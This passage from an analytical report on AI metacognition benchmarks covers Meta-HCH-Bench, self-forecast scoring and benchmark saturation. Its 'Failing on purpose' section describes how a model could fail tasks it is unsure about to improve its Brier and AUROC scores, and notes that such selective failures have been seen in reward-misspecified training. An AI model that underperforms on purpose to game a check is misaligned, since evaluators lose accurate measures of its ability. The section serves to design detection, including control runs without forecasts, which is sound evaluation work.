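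Some evidence suggests that self-prediction distinguishes between models with similar accuracy. In Cacioli's battery of keep-or-withdraw choices, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same overall (0.933 and 0.927), and that score mostly reflects accuracy. Yet Sonnet withdrew a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, and Gemini did not. Part of that difference may arise because Gemini rarely withdrew any answers, as an earlier section explains.

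Results on Humanity's Last Exam, the difficult academic test mentioned earlier, are similar. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists May 2026 results in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 46% of the time with a calibration error of 51%, and GPT-5.4 Pro was right 44% of the time with an error of 38%. A model that always claimed certainty would have an error equal to its share of wrong answers, which for Gemini is 54%. Gemini was therefore close to claiming certainty on every question, while GPT-5.4 Pro expressed noticeably more doubt. These figures don't show whether either model could tell which questions it would get wrong.

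### Meta-HCH-Bench

The most explicit attempt to build a metacognition benchmark that can't saturate is Meta-HCH-Bench, an entry in the metacognition track of DeepMind's 2026 Kaggle contest. Its developers, Masson and Hill, work at Voicetree, which makes software for coordinating AI agents. In *Capability-Controlled Metacognition*, the write-up in the project's code repository, they set out to measure self-knowledge separately from ability.

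The tasks are optimisation problems, which have many valid solutions of different quality. Examples include finding a short round trip through a set of cities, scheduling jobs on machines, and colouring a network so that connected points have different colours. A program generated 210 problems of seven types at two levels of difficulty, and an exact solver found the best solution to each. Masson and Hill kept only problems that the solver could finish within 60 seconds and on which a simple method did at least 15% worse than the best solution.

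A model has up to 30 minutes per problem, and its score falls with both the solution's gap from the best one and the time used:

Score = max(0, 100 − gap in %) − 0.01 × seconds

A solution 5% worse than the best one, found in ten minutes, scores 95 − 6 = 89. Each session then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a plan, names its first subtask and estimates its chance of solving it and the time it will need.
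2. In each working turn, it gives its best solution so far and the probabilities that this solution is within 2%, 5% and 10% of the best possible one. It also estimates the chance that another turn would improve the solution and how many points it would gain, then decides whether to continue.
3. If the model stops, the test program saves its work and forces it to take one more turn. The decision to stop was correct if the extra turn gained no more than its time cost.

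Suppose a model stops and the forced turn takes two minutes, which carries a penalty of 1.2 points. The model was right to stop if the solution improves by only 0.8 points during that turn, but it should have continued if the solution improves by three. Without the forced turn, a tester would have to guess how much the solution would have improved.

One extra turn is a noisy test, however. If another turn carries a two-point penalty and has a 30% chance of gaining five points, it loses half a point on average, so the model is right to stop. The benchmark would still count stopping as a mistake 30% of the time. Averaging over many stops reduces this problem. The forced turn also can't show whether two or three more turns would have raised the net score, or whether the model was right to continue when it did.

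Masson and Hill tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three companies. The skill columns show Brier skill scores, where zero means the predictions were no better than always predicting the base rate.

| Model | Skill at forecasting subtasks | Skill at forecasting solution quality | Average error in expected gain from another turn | Valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1.85 points | 33% |
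| Claude Opus | −0.01 | 0.18 | 1.82 points | 82% |
| Gemini Flash | −0.79 | −0.44 | 5.94 points | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | 0.50 | 0.35 points | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.35 | −2.14 | 2.08 points | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | −3.17 | 7.99 points | 86% |

Models that produced more valid solutions were not better at forecasting the quality of those solutions. Sonnet produced the fewest valid solutions and had the best forecasts, while GPT-5.4 produced many more and had the worst. If this pattern holds, the benchmark measures something that an accuracy test would miss.

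A very negative skill score can come from moderate overconfidence combined with an extreme base rate. A model that reached a given quality 5% of the time but always forecast 44% would have a skill score of −3.20, almost the same as GPT-5.4's. At a success rate of 50%, no constant forecast could score below −1. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures discrimination, is more informative here. It was 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and 0.11 for Gemini 3 Pro, so GPT-5.4's forecasts barely distinguished its better solutions from its worse ones.

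Masson and Hill conclude that each company's models have a characteristic kind of self-knowledge. Two models per company are too few to establish that, and Google's two had opposite profiles. The six models completed a little over 320 sessions, about four per model for each type and difficulty of problem, and Masson and Hill report no margins of error.

The tests of stopping are weaker still. In the first batch of runs, the models stopped after an average of only 1.3 working turns, and the larger models later behaved the same way. Most sessions therefore contained a single decision, nearly always the same one, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how a model would manage a long piece of work.

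The models also overestimated the gain from another turn, by 0.76 points for Sonnet, 2.53 for Gemini Flash and 1.94 for GPT-5.4 mini. They tended to continue only when their estimates exceeded 2.30, 3.60 and 4.79 points respectively. Masson and Hill see these thresholds as roughly equal to the overestimates, as if the models were correcting for them. But the thresholds are 1.4 to 3 times as large, so the models may also have stopped for other reasons, such as a tendency to stop after one answer.

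Two of the six planned measures were unfinished. One compares a model's performance with its observed best, and the other compares the model's choice of problems with the best choice given its own forecasts. These are the two measures Masson and Hill designed to remove the effect of ability, so the results so far do not test their central claim.

Extraction errors could also distort the scores, because a Gemini Flash model extracts the forecasts from each model's free text. Such errors badly distorted a measure of self-knowledge in Cacioli's atlas. The time penalty uses clock time, so a slow server lowers a model's score. Masson and Hill suggest penalizing token use instead where developers disclose token counts.

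### What happens as success approaches 0% or 100%

Even though the correct forecasts change as a model changes, the benchmark can still saturate if the correct forecast becomes the same for every task. On a fixed set of pass-or-fail tasks, always predicting success is nearly perfect when a model's pass rate is close to 100%, and always predicting failure is nearly perfect when it is close to zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* warns that an easy task can produce a high metacognition score by accident.

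The variance of a pass-or-fail result with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and vanishes at both ends. For a whole set of tasks, it splits into two parts:

ȳ(1 − ȳ) = variance of μ between tasks + average of μ(1 − μ)

As before, ȳ is the model's overall success rate and μ is its expected accuracy on a task. The left side is the Brier score for always forecasting the base rate. The last term comes from luck, which no forecast can remove. The variance of μ is therefore the most a model can improve on that score by predicting which tasks it will pass. If the model solves 98% of the tasks, that improvement is at most 0.0196.

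A skill score rescales this narrow range and AUROC is unaffected by it, but neither increases the number of failures in the data. The table shows how precisely a test with 1,000 tasks can measure an AUROC of 0.75. The range of standard errors reflects different assumptions about how the forecasts are distributed.

| Success rate | Failures | Brier score of the base rate | Standard error of AUROC |
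|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.03 |
| 98% | 20 | 0.02 | 0.04–0.06 |
| 99.8% | 2 | 0.002 | 0.14–0.20 |

With 500 failures each, two models need to differ by about 0.04 before the difference is unlikely to be chance. With 20 failures each, the gap must be 0.12 to 0.18, which is larger than the gap between most of the leading models in earlier sections. Adding tasks that the models always solve barely helps, because the 20 failures limit the precision. A tester would need 25,000 tasks to collect 500 failures from a model with a 98% success rate.

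GPT-6.2 Astra has already nearly saturated Humanity's First Exam, failing only about ten of the 136 families. If a tester asked it to predict which families it would fail, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of 0.07 to 0.09, which is too large to distinguish good self-prediction from mediocre.

A metacognition benchmark with fixed pass-or-fail tasks saturates at about the same time as an accuracy test on the same tasks. To avoid this, the tester has to keep replacing tasks that have become too easy.

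### When every model scores zero

Masson and Hill's benchmark scores forecasts and decisions to stop, not solutions. They claim it therefore stays informative even if every model scores 0% on the underlying problems, but whether this is true depends on what "0%" means.

The claim is reasonable if it means that no model finds the best possible solution. One solution may still be 3% worse than the best and another 40% worse, and it is useful for a model to be able to tell them apart. As with forecasts of success on pass-or-fail tasks, forecasts of quality are informative as long as the model's expected quality varies from problem to problem.

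If it means that every solution is invalid, or more than 10% worse than the best, then the correct answer to all three quality questions is always "no". A model that always gives a probability of zero then gets a perfect score without distinguishing between problems.

A benchmark of hopeless problems can still distinguish models by when they stop. A model that works for the full 30 minutes without producing anything useful scores −18, while one that gives up at once scores about zero. But once models have learned to quit immediately, they all score the same. The tester therefore needs a mixture of problems on which more work helps and problems on which it doesn't, so that neither "always stop" nor "always continue" is the best policy.

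Difficulty is also limited. Masson and Hill require the exact solver to finish within 60 seconds, which caps how hard a problem can be, and a model that could run the same solver would find the best solution within a minute. A tester could avoid the cap by building each problem from a hidden solution, for example by colouring the nodes of a network first and then connecting only nodes of different colours. The tester could also measure quality against the best solution anyone has found, although the scores would then change whenever someone found a better one.

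### Reaching the limit of forecasting skill

Forecasting skill also has a maximum. In the design described earlier, with equal numbers of tasks at five levels of expected accuracy, even perfect forecasts made in advance would have a skill score of only 0.32. If all the leading models scored about 0.3, the benchmark would be saturated, and harder tasks would not help.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is welcome when it means that models have mastered what the benchmark measures. A model that knew its exact chance of success on every new task would no longer have the problem that metacognition benchmarks are meant to detect. In the most recent experiments, coding agents made poor forecasts about their own work, which suggests that models were still far from this.

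Scores may instead stop distinguishing models well below the maximum. In the earlier example of two models that fail mostly the same questions, forecasts based only on how hard each question is score almost as well as forecasts based on perfect self-knowledge would. If every leading model learned to recognise hard questions, their scores would be close together even if some had much more self-knowledge than others. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation. A tester can reduce it by using more questions on which similar models get different results.

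Training may make such a benchmark saturate sooner. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, a single round of training removed nearly all of a model's calibration error on familiar questions but improved discrimination much less. A benchmark that scores only calibration would therefore saturate before one that scores discrimination.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The researchers trained three of them to predict their accuracy on some kinds of task, such as counting, then tested their predictions on other kinds. Training on its own results taught a model its overall accuracy, but did not reliably teach it which kinds of task it found hard, beyond what it would have learned from another model's results. New kinds of task can therefore stay informative after developers have trained their models on the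 old ones.

Coaching through the prompt may also help, but the evidence is thin. In a pilot with 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Masson and Hill had a model reflect on its reasoning in three stages. Accuracy rose from 18% to 24%, and the Brier score improved from 0.305 to 0.271, which they present as evidence that metacognition can be coached. But both times the model's forecasts were worse than a constant forecast equal to its accuracy, which would have scored 0.148 before coaching and 0.182 after. With 100 questions, the gain in accuracy could also be due to chance.

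Developers are supposed to improve what a benchmark measures, so a rise in scores after training does not make the benchmark invalid. Higher scores become a problem when models learn the benchmark's task types so well that their scores no longer predict how they will do elsewhere.

### Failing on purpose

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecaster can't affect the result. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster has no such influence, and finds this assumption stated explicitly as early as 1956. The assumption is false for a language model predicting its own failures, because the model produces both the forecast and the result. As the previous section explains, it can get a perfect Brier score by forecasting failure and then giving a wrong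 answer.

A model can improve its forecasting scores by deliberately failing only the tasks it is unsure about. Suppose it has a 95% chance of solving 60 tasks and a 50% chance of solving another 40. Honest forecasts would give it a Brier score of 0.13 and an accuracy of 77%. If it deliberately failed the 40 uncertain tasks and forecast 0% for them, its Brier score would improve to 0.03 and its AUROC would also rise, but its accuracy would fall to 57%. Tan and colleagues observed similar selective failures in models trained with badly designed rewards, so a developer who trained a model on a benchmark's Brier score alone could cause them unintentionally.

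Better scoring rules offer only partial protection. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can encourage forecasters to manipulate results, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can audit the forecaster. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that change the outcome by being made, such as public predictions about the stock market. It shows that if there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, some rules make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. It also proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

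Both conditions are a problem for metacognition benchmarks. A model has few limits on its influence over its own result, since it can nearly always fail on purpose. Solution quality, which keeps a benchmark informative when no model finds the best answer, can take many values. A model could aim for a mediocre solution whose quality it can predict exactly. Masson and Hill's overall score discourages this by rewarding better solutions, but their separate forecast scores do not.

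During training, developers can remove the incentive by adding a reward for right answers to the Brier score. In the version Damani and colleagues used, right and wrong answers both earn zero when given with 0% confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, makes the right answer earn more, either by giving the Brier term a weight of one-third or by guaranteeing that every right answer earns at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0.

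A benchmark that added such a large reward for right answers would mostly rank models by ability again, which defeats its purpose. A better check is to run the model on some of the same tasks without asking for forecasts. In the example above, its accuracy would be 20 points higher in those runs, which would expose the deliberate failures. Collecting the forecast and the attempt in separate sessions also helps, because the model then attempts the task without access to the forecast it has to match. But it could still consistently fail on purpose at any task that looks hard, including in the runs without forecasts.

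zxsimon raises a more general doubt about whether models make their best effort in any test, given reports that some do better when a prompt describes dire consequences for failure. The tester could vary the prompt to see whether accuracy changes. If it does, the forecasts should refer to the same prompt that the model receives during the attempt, since a forecast for ordinary effort may be wrong for exceptional effort.

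### Comparing models on different tasks

Replacing easy tasks keeps each model's success rate away from 0% and 100%, but strong and weak models then take different tests. Matching the spread of difficulty across the tests makes the comparison somewhat fairer, though one model's results may still be easier to predict than another's.

A model may have a higher AUROC for predicting its own failures because the hard questions are easier to spot, not because it has better self-knowledge. To check, a tester can have an outside forecaster, such as a third model, predict the same results. Suppose a strong model has an AUROC of 0.65 on olympiad problems and a weak one has 0.75 on school algebra, where the hard problems may simply be longer. If the forecaster has an AUROC of 0.60 on the olympiad results and 0.74 on the algebra results, the strong model adds 0.05 to what an outsider could predict from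 the questions, and the weak one adds only 0.01.

The comparison is still imperfect because the outside forecaster may know more about one subject than the other. The tester also has to use the same forecaster every year. Otherwise, a better forecaster would make new models seem to have less self-knowledge than old ones.

A tester can give two models of similar ability some of the same tasks, chosen so that each model has a real chance of passing and of failing. The tester can then compare a new model with an old one through a chain of such comparisons between the models released in between. Each comparison adds error. If the errors are independent and each comparison has a standard error of 0.02, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.04. A metacognition benchmark can therefore still compare this year's leading models well while becoming less reliable for measuring progress over many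 years.

### Conditions for lasting resistance

Resistance to saturation is plausible if the benchmark meets the following conditions:

- **Fresh tasks.** The tester generates new tasks for each round, can make them harder, and can mark them without relying on another model's opinion. Some kinds of task are new in every round, so that training on old rounds is not enough.
- **Uncertain results.** Each model gets tasks on which its expected accuracy ranges from low to high, with hundreds of successes and hundreds of failures. For graded tasks, expected quality varies widely instead.
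- **Real decisions.** More work pays off on some tasks and not on others, and models take enough turns for their decisions to differ.
- **Separate runs.** The tester chooses the tasks using one set of runs and scores the forecasts against another. Extra runs without forecasts reveal whether the model is failing on purpose.
- **Common comparisons.** Models of similar ability share some tasks, and the same outside forecaster predicts every model's results.
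- **A rule for revision.** The tester publishes margins of error and decides in advance when to replace the tasks, for example once the top five models are statistically indistinguishable.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend several of these measures for benchmarks in general, including regular updates, larger tests and criteria for retiring them. Meta-HCH-Bench already has generated tasks, exact marking and graded quality. Its next version would need many more sessions per model, and problems that reward working for more than one or two turns.
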